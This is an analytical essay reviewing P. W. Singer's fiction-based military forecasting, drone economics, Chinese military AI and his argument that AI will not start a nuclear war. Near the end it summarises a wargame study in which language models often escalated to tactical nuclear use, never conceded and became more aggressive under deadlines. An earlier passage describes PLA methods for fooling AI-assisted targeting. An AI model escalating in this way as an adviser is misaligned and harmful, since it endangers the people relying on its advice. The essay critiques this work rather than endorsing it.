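In *Useful Fiction*, a list of his articles, Singer labels *Thinking The Unthinkable* a study for the Canadian military. The paper is an essay, with no experiment and no comparison group. Its evidence is that the authors have briefed more than 75 organisations, that *Ghost Fleet* prompted several investigations, and that the US Navy gave the novel's name to a $3.6 billion programme of unmanned ships. New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* shows that much of this evidence comes from the authors themselves. The ship programme is the weakest evidence, because sailors were calling mothballed ships a ghost fleet long before the novel was written.

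The essay also relies on an article by the political scientists Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave, who argued that fiction gives people "synthetic experiences" that shape how they see world politics. Their main case was Tom Clancy's influence on American officials in the 1980s. Valerie Hudson agreed in a symposium on the article (Sabaratnam, Hudson and colleagues 2019, *Popular Culture Matters*) that stories can influence policy, but she doubted that anyone could measure the effect by collecting officials' admissions that a book had moved them, because each official has many other stories in mind.

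In an experiment reported in Good Authority, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Half answered questions about science fiction films first, and half answered them afterwards. The survey also tested the phrase "killer robots". Neither the reminder of the films nor the phrase made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and more strongly so if the film questions came first. This is evidence against the idea that a passing mention of the Terminator sways the public, but it reveals little about how a researched novel affects an officer who spends a weekend reading it. A direct test would give some officers the story and others the report, then compare their decisions months later.

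Montgomery and Nelson (2020) report in *The Rise of the Futurists* that Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefense after reading the thriller *The Cobra Event*, though its premise was biologically implausible. His reaction supports Singer and Cole's claim that stories work. It also suggests that a story can influence policy whether or not it is accurate, so the endnotes in Singer and Cole's novels matter more for whether a resulting decision is sound than for whether a reader acts at all.

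### "Ghost Fleet"

In *Ghost Fleet*, a council of officers and businessmen called the Directorate has replaced the Chinese Communist Party. The Directorate attacks first in space, cutting off American satellite communications. Malicious code hidden in Chinese-made microchips then disables American weapons. China has also learned to find nuclear submarines at sea, and it destroys them, sinks much of the Pacific fleet and occupies Hawaii.

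The American recovery depends partly on old equipment. The Navy brings back reserve ships, which are protected because they predate the digital networks that China has broken into. It also refits the USS *Zumwalt*, a real stealth destroyer, with a railgun, which fires shells using electromagnetic force instead of explosives. Drones fight throughout the novel, and Singer told Jack Detsch in *Peter W. Singer on Ghost Fleet, China, and Strategy* (2015) that he and Cole had asked fighter pilots how they would feel about flying beside drones.

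"Ghost Fleet" warns that a military that depends on networks and foreign parts can lose both at once. Events have partly supported this. In 2022 the Pentagon paused deliveries of the F-35 fighter after finding a Chinese alloy in one of its magnets. That confirmed the dependence on Chinese suppliers, though nobody had sabotaged the part. Earlier that year, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's military used. They attacked equipment on the ground, not the satellites, and Ukraine soon had Elon Musk's Starlink as a substitute. As in the novel, the war opened with an attack on satellite communications, but the damage was easier to repair.

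The novel's war is much less convincing than its parts. In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, Jacobsen, an Air Force colonel, calls the invasion of Hawaii outlandish and points out that replacing the Communist Party lets the authors avoid asking what the Party wants. The novel barely addresses the risk of nuclear war. Jacobsen still thinks its greatest contribution may have been to popularise the idea that a war with China was possible and needed preparation. He adds that it complemented a push already under way in Washington to turn military attention to the Pacific.

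### "Burn-In", police robots and domestic drones

In *Burn-In*, Lara Keegan, an FBI agent and former Marine, has to test a police robot called TAMS. The title is an engineering term for running a new machine hard until its faults appear. Keegan takes the robot on real cases while a terrorist turns Washington's automated systems against the city. Her husband, a lawyer, has lost his career to software and does piecework online. Many others in the novel are in his position, and their anger threatens the country as much as the terrorist does.

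The technology in "Burn-In" is messier than the plot. Keegan's glasses can identify faces from street cameras, but Cole and Singer explain that they connect poorly to the city police's older equipment because the two forces have different budgets. That seems more accurate than most forecasts about government computing.

Singer had been thinking about police robots for some time. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached explosives to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. Vice's *Are Robots Really the Future of War?* called this the first confirmed killing by an unmanned ground vehicle. Singer said it was a first only for policing, since soldiers in Iraq had improvised much the same weapon by fixing mines to small scouting robots.

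An officer steered the Dallas robot throughout, so the case has little to do with autonomy and is closer to Singer's argument about remote war. Police may normally kill to stop an immediate threat to life, but that threat is harder to show when a robot takes the officers out of danger. Singer had raised the wider problem in *The Predator Comes Home*, a 2013 Brookings primer that treated domestic drones as both a huge business opportunity and a source of hard political, moral and legal questions.

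Cities have been cautious about police robots since "Burn-In" was published. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police kill with remote-controlled robots in extreme cases, then reversed themselves about a week later after protests. New York's police tried out a wheeled patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023 and withdrew it within months. It was far less capable than TAMS, the robot in the novel. It could not climb stairs, and officers had to accompany it.

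### "Call of Duty" and how robots are supposed to look

Singer thinks science fiction and military technology shape each other. He told Vice about a Pentagon-style planning exercise that simulated future wars. Its organisers had illustrated battlefield robots with pictures from films such as *The Terminator*, and he asked why they hadn't used photographs of robots already in service. When he told game designers that a machine was unrealistic, they replied that this was how robots were supposed to look. Officers then see the designers' robots on a screen and assume that the technology is heading in that direction.

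Singer consulted on *Call of Duty: Black Ops II*, a 2012 game that takes place largely in 2025. The game has insect-sized drones, autonomous aircraft and miniature tanks but no humanoid robot soldiers, which was a good guess for 2025. Its plot also includes a Chinese ban on exports of rare earths, the metals used in many weapons, and China tightened its export controls on them in 2025. Singer advised on the game but did not write it, so he can take only some of the credit.

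Films are one reason for building robots with legs. Another, Singer points out, is that people design buildings for their own bodies, so a machine that has to climb stairs may do best with a similar shape.

### Eight forecasts scored

Singer's forecasts are easier to judge one at a time than as a general vision of robotic war. These eight are specific enough to check, although several have no deadline.

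| Forecast | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2009: the US will have as many as 12,000 ground robots in Iraq by the end of 2008 | Wrong | A 2011 Pentagon roadmap counted about 8,000 in Iraq and Afghanistan together since the wars began |
| 2009: robots will be a billion times more powerful in about 25 years | Almost certainly wrong | They should be over a million times more powerful by now; the best AI chips have improved by a factor of thousands |
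| 2009: armed autonomous robots "are coming to war" | Right | Ukraine has used the Saker Scout, which can attack without human oversight |
| 2015: China will probably build more warships and warplanes than any other country in each year to 2017 | Right on ships, unclear on planes | From 2014 to 2018 China launched more naval vessels than Britain's whole navy has, according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies |
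| 2015: any future battle is highly likely to involve unmanned systems | Right | Both sides in Ukraine rely on drones |
| 2015: a railgun on the *Zumwalt* will work in battle (*Ghost Fleet*) | Wrong so far | The Navy stopped developing the gun in 2021 |
| 2016: armies will not have many legged robots in ten years | Right | Armies use some robot dogs, but far fewer than drones |
| 2020: automation will cost many professionals their jobs (*Burn-In*) | Undecided | The novel's mass unemployment has not arrived, but it gave no firm date |

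Singer predicts the direction of change better than its amount. Some of his correct predictions were also fairly safe. When he told Detsch that drones would appear in any future battle, he added that every side fighting in Iraq against Islamic State already had them.

Singer's forecast about legged robots deserves more credit, because he gave a date and went against the fashion. He told Vice in late 2016 that no army had deployed a legged robot and that it was hard to imagine "lots of legged systems" in ten years. Since then, the US Air Force has patrolled a Florida base with robot dogs, and Chinese troops brought one carrying a rifle to an exercise with Cambodia in 2024. Ukraine, by comparison, makes drones by the million. Whether he was right depends on what counts as "lots", and the answer could change in a few years. He also said engineers would have solved walking in 50 years, which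 now looks very cautious, since commercial robot dogs already climb stairs and get up after a fall.

The railgun is the clearest failed prediction in *Ghost Fleet*, because the plot depends on it. Jacobsen notes that an admiral in the novel thinks the gun could change the war, and that the story ends with one of its shells hitting a decisive target. In reality, the Navy spent roughly half a billion dollars on the technology without ever putting a gun on a ship, and it is now fitting the *Zumwalt* with hypersonic missiles. The idea survives in President Trump's plan for new battleships, announced in December 2025, which included a railgun.

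*Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (Singer and Cole, 2025) lists the Navy "retiring" the railgun too early among the ways the novel came true. This is generous, because the gun works in the novel, and calling the real one's retirement premature assumes that it would have worked too. Cole told Building the Base that he and Singer had given a mothballed weapon a starring role to show how hard such technology is, but the Navy was still developing the railgun when the book came out.

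The other successes they list are sounder. China and Russia have grown closer militarily, and their bombers have flown joint patrols since 2019, although they have not gone to war together against the United States as they do in the novel. A billionaire obsessed with space has also become important to national security. When the interviewer asked what had not developed as they expected, Singer and Cole named only information warfare, which they'd had too little room to cover. They did not mention that the Communist Party, which has lost power in the novel, still governs China.

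### Objections and replies

Montgomery and Nelson explain why a good story can mislead even when its details are accurate. People tend to judge a detailed sequence of events as more likely than a vague one, even though each added event can only make the whole sequence less likely. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. If a plot needs five independent events, each with a 50 percent chance, the chance of all five is about 3 percent. The endnotes in *Ghost Fleet* can show that each weapon is real, but not that China would use them all together to invade Hawaii. The research may even make the problem worse by making the whole plot seem as credible as its parts.

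*Ghost Fleet* begins with a surprise attack, and such scenarios can seriously affect planners. In 1960, 90 percent of the nuclear war scenarios at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, began with a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. According to Montgomery and Nelson, planning for surprise attacks encouraged governments to keep missiles ready to launch at short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

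Readers can also mistake fiction for a forecast without encouragement from planners. In 2018 Prabowo Subianto, then Indonesia's opposition leader and now its president, warned audiences that foreign experts expected the country to no longer exist by 2030. His source was *Ghost Fleet*, which mentions Indonesia's collapse in passing.

Singer replied that the stories are "not predictions, but tools for better thinking" when Defense One (2026) launched a monthly column of them called "Fictional Intelligence". Cole and Singer add that a story may be most useful when it prevents what it describes, and that planners should combine it with other methods. This is reasonable, but it makes the method very hard to fault. They count an event from the novel that happens as a "Ghost Fleet moment", and if an event doesn't happen, the warning may have prevented it. They can't fairly disclaim prediction while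 also claiming credit for successful predictions.

The column is a better answer because it offers many futures instead of one. According to Defense One, its subjects so far include smart sea mines, unbreakable encryption for ordinary citizens, and an America that has overtaken China in hypersonic weapons. Montgomery and Nelson recommend such variety because planners who see several scenarios are less likely to fix on one, though they warn that some planners will pick a favourite anyway.

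Singer and Cole also sell the method through their company, Useful Fiction, which has worked with more than 60 partners. Its page *Proven Impact* consists of praise from clients. They told War on the Rocks that their stories helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise." They present this as a point in the method's favor, but a taxpayer might reasonably ask why ordinary analysis had failed to justify the money, and whether the stories added a missing reason or just made the case more exciting.

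## Cheap drones, competition with China and the risk of nuclear war

In December 2025 Singer published two essays about what the US military pays to destroy its targets. In one, *The awful arithmetic of our wars*, published in Defense One, he argued that the United States spends far more to destroy each target than its enemies spend to replace it, and that a country in that position can lose a war it seems to be winning.

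### The "awful arithmetic"

Singer gives the example of Poland, where 19 Russian drones crossed the border in September 2025. They were Gerberas, which cost as little as $10,000 each and often serve as decoys. NATO sent up fighters, radar planes and helicopters, and shot down four of the drones with missiles costing $1.6 million each. If each drone took one missile, NATO spent $6.4 million on missiles to destroy drones worth as little as $40,000. That is 160 times as much, not counting fuel.

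The US Navy's defense of Red Sea shipping against the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. The Navy reportedly fired 220 missiles, which cost about $756 million at the prices Singer gives. He worries that China could fire millions of munitions.

Defense One's *Sinking speedboats with a supercarrier* (2025) made a similar cost comparison for Operation Southern Spear, the American campaign against alleged drug smugglers in the Caribbean. The fleet cost more than $40 billion to buy. The boats it was sinking cost at most $400,000 each, and their crewmen reportedly earned $500 a trip. Singer calculated that each Reaper drone cost 66,000 times what a crewman earned per trip.

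That ratio means little, because a Reaper flies for years and the $500 covers one voyage. Singer also wrote that the American forces cost "at least seven times" the smugglers' annual revenue. By his own figures, the ships and aircraft cost about $42 billion and the cocaine sells for $6.25 billion to $8.75 billion, so the ratio is about five to seven.

The US would have spent most of the money on the same ships and crews wherever they were. CSIS's *Ongoing Military Operations Around Venezuela Cost $31 Million per Day* estimated that only about $2.8 million of the daily cost was on top of the normal budget. Estimates of the total cost by the end of March 2026 differ widely. Homestead and Kavanagh (2026), in *Budgetary Costs of U.S. Military Operations in Venezuela*, put it at $4.7 billion or more, while the Pentagon's inspector general counted about $647 million, according to Washington Examiner's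 *US military's Operation Southern Spear has cost more than $640 million* (2026). The higher figure also includes a raid on Venezuela itself.

Singer's forecast was more accurate than his ratios. He wrote that President Trump would soon have to escalate or withdraw. About a month later, according to Bloomberg's *Trump's Caribbean Surge Nears $3 Billion Price Tag So Far* (2026), US special forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. Nothing in the public record shows that cost drove the decision to capture him. The expensive campaign also continued, with at least ten more strikes on boats after March.

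### Drones and legacy platforms

Singer treats Ukraine as the model for a cheaper way to fight. In New America's *One Year In* (2023), he declared the long debate over whether drones mattered in conventional war "now over". According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and more than 500 made 4.5 million in 2025. The US Army planned to buy 50,000 in 2026. Even modest American orders have arrived late. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems in one drone programme by mid-2026. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) identified eight bottlenecks that slow such purchases.

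Singer also blames an attachment to legacy platforms, the expensive, long-established weapons that a military keeps buying, such as crewed fighters and aircraft carriers. Singer (2025), in *An Army of Humans and Machines Working Together*, predicted that "long beloved weapons and even unit types" would disappear, as the Army's mounted dragoons had. He does not expect all large weapons to disappear. His list of articles, *Future of War and Tech*, includes a 2022 article titled "Warships are evolving, but they won't go away".

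Sceptics think drones add to older weapons more than they replace them. In *The Drone and AI Delusion*, the pseudonymous military blogger Secretary of Defense Rock (2025) accused technology investors of mistaking tactical disruption for strategic transformation. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Fried (2025) doubted that aerial drones would stay dominant as defenses against them improved. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill (2025) argued that the lessons of Ukraine go beyond the drone as a weapon and that the people behind it also deserve attention.

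The fighting in Ukraine supports both sides. Singer himself wrote in 2023 that drones had helped even more by guiding artillery than by firing their own missiles. Drones used this way make artillery more useful. In 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI credited small drones with 60 to 70 percent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, but also found that drones worked best in combination with artillery.

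Singer's best evidence comes from the 2026 war with Iran. The United States and Israel opened the war with nearly 900 strikes in twelve hours, and Iran responded with hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of one-way drones, according to Fox News' *US military is powerful enough to crush enemies*. RUSI reports that the United States used up about half its Patriot interceptors, which will take four to five years to replace.

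That shortage is a stronger argument than any price ratio. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* calls the simple comparison of missile and drone prices misleading, and a $2 million missile is well worth its price if it saves a destroyer. But even if every shot is justified, a navy or air defense unit that runs out of missiles can no longer protect anything.

The case against expensive offensive weapons is weaker. In June 2025 American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Iran's buried nuclear sites, in an operation that cost $196 million by one estimate. No cheap drone could have carried one of those bombs. But the expense did not guarantee success. Arquilla (2026) judged in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power had failed against Iran even with AI's help.

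### China's military AI

When Singer counts missiles, he is thinking mainly of China. In a series of Defense One articles in 2025, he took China's military AI seriously but described the PLA as wanting AI to strengthen control from above.

In Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* (2025), Singer and Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, discussed the Chinese language model that had alarmed American investors that winter. Chinese commentators presented DeepSeek as proof that American limits on chip exports had failed. Graham and Singer pointed out that the company had relied on chips from the American firm Nvidia, but they thought the belief that the limits had failed might matter as much as the facts, because both governments would act on it. PLA researchers hope to use the model throughout the command chain and to run it on less advanced Chinese processors, according to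 the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) describes a system made by the arms company Norinco, which the PLA tried in an exercise. The system sends out drones, uses their data to build a picture of the battlefield, tracks targets and assigns strikes, but people give the order to fire. Much of this description comes from a video at Norinco's air show booth, which is poor evidence of how well the system works. Singer notes that the PLA still has to make such tools reliable and fit them into a centralised command.

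Singer showed in *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (Defense One, 2025) that Chinese officers also plan to attack the enemy's AI. In an exercise in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side's AI-assisted targeting mistook these for real units. Its guns revealed their own positions by firing at the decoys, and it lost more than half its firing units.

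The PLA's newspaper divides this kind of warfare into attacks on data, algorithms and computing power. A coating can give one vehicle the radar signature of another, for example, and jamming can tie up the enemy's computers with noise. The PLA also trains its officers to notice when a machine is wrong and overrule it.

Singer says the PLA's baseline is still to keep a human in the loop, and he quotes no Chinese evidence against it. In 2009 he was much more suspicious when American officials gave the same assurance. The jamming he warned about that year could also disrupt control from Beijing, so the more the PLA depends on that control, the more it may need machines that can operate on their own.

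### "LikeWar" and deception

Singer and Emerson Brooking had written about deceiving people in *LikeWar* (2018), a book on how governments and armed groups use social media as a weapon. Singer later defined likewar as "the hacking of people on the networks" by making information go viral through likes and shares. Bots can make a message look popular, and a platform's algorithm then shows it to more people.

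The information doesn't have to be false. Singer's main example from Ukraine is President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, whose support rose from 23 to 91 percent after the invasion as his messages from Kyiv spread. Part of that rise was surely the usual rallying around a leader under attack. The first deepfakes of a major war also appeared in Ukraine, but the best known, a video of Zelenskyy telling his troops to surrender, fooled few people.

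Defense One's *Ukraine and the future of deception in war* (2025) summarises a report on battlefield deception by Singer and Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general. The US military's European Command helped fund the report. Singer and Ryan start from the old rules that people are easiest to fool when a lie fits what they already expect, and that a lie is more convincing when it reaches them through several channels. New technology makes it easier to use several channels. A swarm of cheap drones makes it harder for an army to hide, but it can also make a force seem to appear out of nowhere.

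In *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*, Singer (2025) gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine hid small drones in lorries and used them to blow up a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft. Satellites and AI had not lifted the fog of war, as many people had expected them to. The operation also qualifies his argument about cost, because the drones reportedly cost under $500 each but would have been useless without the plan to smuggle them close to the airfields.

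### Why leaders will not delegate a launch

Singer's essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers in June 2026, brings together arms races, deception and speed. He argues that research on AI and nuclear weapons focuses on the possibility of a machine launching them, which he thinks no government will allow.

Some of his reasons are technical and legal. An enemy might manipulate the data going into the system, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. A US law calls for a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch. Singer accepts that technology may improve and that governments can change or ignore laws.

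He relies more on a political argument. Leaders are confident in their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who proposed giving it up would face public outrage. A dictator would be even less willing, and in China the authority to launch belongs to one man, the chairman of the Central Military Commission.

Armed forces also have little use for AI in nuclear strikes. In the Iran war, they needed it to repeatedly find hidden mobile launchers, strike them and check the result, which Singer compares to finding a needle in a moving haystack. Nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance, and he compares using them to setting fire to the haystack.

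He adds that none of the more than 9,000 AI-related requests the PLA published for suppliers concerned nuclear decisions. His source appears to be CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, which describes mostly small projects with deadlines of three to six months. An army would be very unlikely to buy nuclear command software that way, so the absence of such requests proves little.

### Three dangers

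Singer thinks AI makes people more likely to start a nuclear war, and the first danger is an arms race. Before the First World War, Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 and still felt able to compete. China has deterred the United States with 16 percent as many warheads. But leaders would not feel safe with 16 percent as much AI as a rival, because they think the winner of an AI race will take everything.

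He concedes that they may be right. An AI that pulled ahead could "conceivably become infinitely better than its competition, forever". This idea is close to the singularity, which in 2009 he had treated mostly as other people's prediction. It also makes the danger worse than he says, because a government that expected to fall behind permanently would have a reason to attack first.

The second danger is misperception. AI helps armies deceive each other, spreads convincing fakes in politics, and makes mistakes of its own. Leaders may also overestimate it. In 1914 European generals believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and Singer hears similar claims about AI today. Software is harder to measure than missiles are to count, so rivals may wrongly imagine that they are behind, as Americans did with Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s. Singer's evidence for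 political fakes is weaker. American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to or shared AI-generated images, but that is far less serious than ordering a strike because of one.

The third danger he describes is speed. Leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. Singer argues that hypersonic weapons, which use AI to maneuver around defenses, cut this to under ten minutes. People in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Some of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in its first days, and Kennedy's advisers had time to reject them.

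Singer therefore wants to reduce the incentives to race, for instance by improving defenses, and to teach political and military leaders what AI can and can't do. In arms control, his priority is limiting hypersonic weapons.

### The King's College study

Singer opens the essay with two claims about a King's College London study that the study does not support. He writes that language models in the study "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", and he says a newspaper headline was accurate in describing the models as more willing than humans to start a nuclear war.

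In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and simulated accidents occasionally made an action more extreme than the model had chosen.

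The 95 percent is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which include alerts and posturing. Actual use of nuclear weapons was less common but still frequent.

| Model | Crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately in one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

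No humans took part in the study, so it cannot show that models are more warlike than people. An earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive.

Singer also misses why the results matter. Payne studied the models because governments are exploring their use as advisers, and two of his findings would be worrying in an adviser. The models never made a concession, even when losing, and GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully isolate the deadlines' effect. All three models are also now outdated. Even so, an adviser that becomes more aggressive as time runs out would make Singer's third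 danger worse.

Other simulations have produced more restraint. Leo Keay, in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, supplied an AI model with military doctrine and historical cases and ran hundreds of versions of future wars, including one over Taiwan. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a campaign, and that use usually stayed limited. The results evidently depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the game.

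### Delegation by degrees

Keay agrees with Singer that people must make the decision, but he wants AI to map out the ways a crisis could escalate. Singer's argument is weakest here, because he says that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgment, when the advice may have formed that judgment. If software interprets the warning data and drafts the first options, and leaders under pressure settle on the first options they hear, the software could greatly influence a choice that a president still makes. Similarly, the crew of the *Vincennes* made their own decision after Aegis had shown them a fighter.

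In 2009 Singer worried that humans would gradually hand over decisions to machines. He now seems to treat delegation as a single decision that a leader would refuse to make. But the Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* describes a Pentagon drive to automate more of the nuclear command system for speed and accuracy, which could reduce the human role without anyone proposing to remove it.

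In 2019 the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin went further, suggesting that the United States consider an automated command system. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) argued against them. The Soviet Union had already built Perimeter, which was designed to pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if an attack killed the leadership. Those officers kept a human in the loop, which supports Singer. But Soviet leaders agreed in advance to give up the final decision because they feared dying before they could make it.

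### Do hypersonic weapons need AI?

The weapons Singer names, including Russia's Avangard and America's Dark Eagle, are boost-glide missiles. A rocket accelerates a glider to high speed, and the glider then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. The US Air Force flew one in 1959, so the basic design does not depend on AI, although better software may improve the glider's steering.

His claim about warning time is partly right. A glider flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radar detects it later, but infrared satellites can still detect the rocket's launch. The physicists Cameron Tracy and David Wright calculated in 2020 that existing satellites could also detect the glider for most of its flight, and that a ballistic missile on a low path could cover the same intercontinental distance faster. The loss of warning is therefore greatest for a country that relies on radar. Very short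 warning times also existed before these weapons, because a submarine near an enemy's coast can fire a ballistic missile that arrives in roughly ten minutes.

Limits on hypersonic missiles may still be a good idea. Inspectors can count the missiles, and the New START treaty covered Russia's Avangard until the treaty expired in February 2026. But such limits would address a danger that comes mainly from missiles and would do little about AI.

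### Are nuclear pledges "purely symbolic"?

Singer dismisses measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as "purely symbolic", but earlier in the same essay he counts a US law and the agreement between Biden and Xi among the reasons nobody will delegate a launch to AI. In their 2016 essay for Wired, he and Heather Roff had proposed putting nuclear command off limits.

Governments will find such a promise easiest to make before anyone wants the system, and it would give officials something to cite if a frightened leadership asked for another Perimeter. Singer could object that promising not to do something nobody wants to do wastes diplomats' time. His history of submarine warfare supports a better objection, since it shows how quickly a government can drop a promise once war begins.

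Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but its requirement would be weak, because an officer who spent 20 seconds approving a target from Lavender would also count as "involved".
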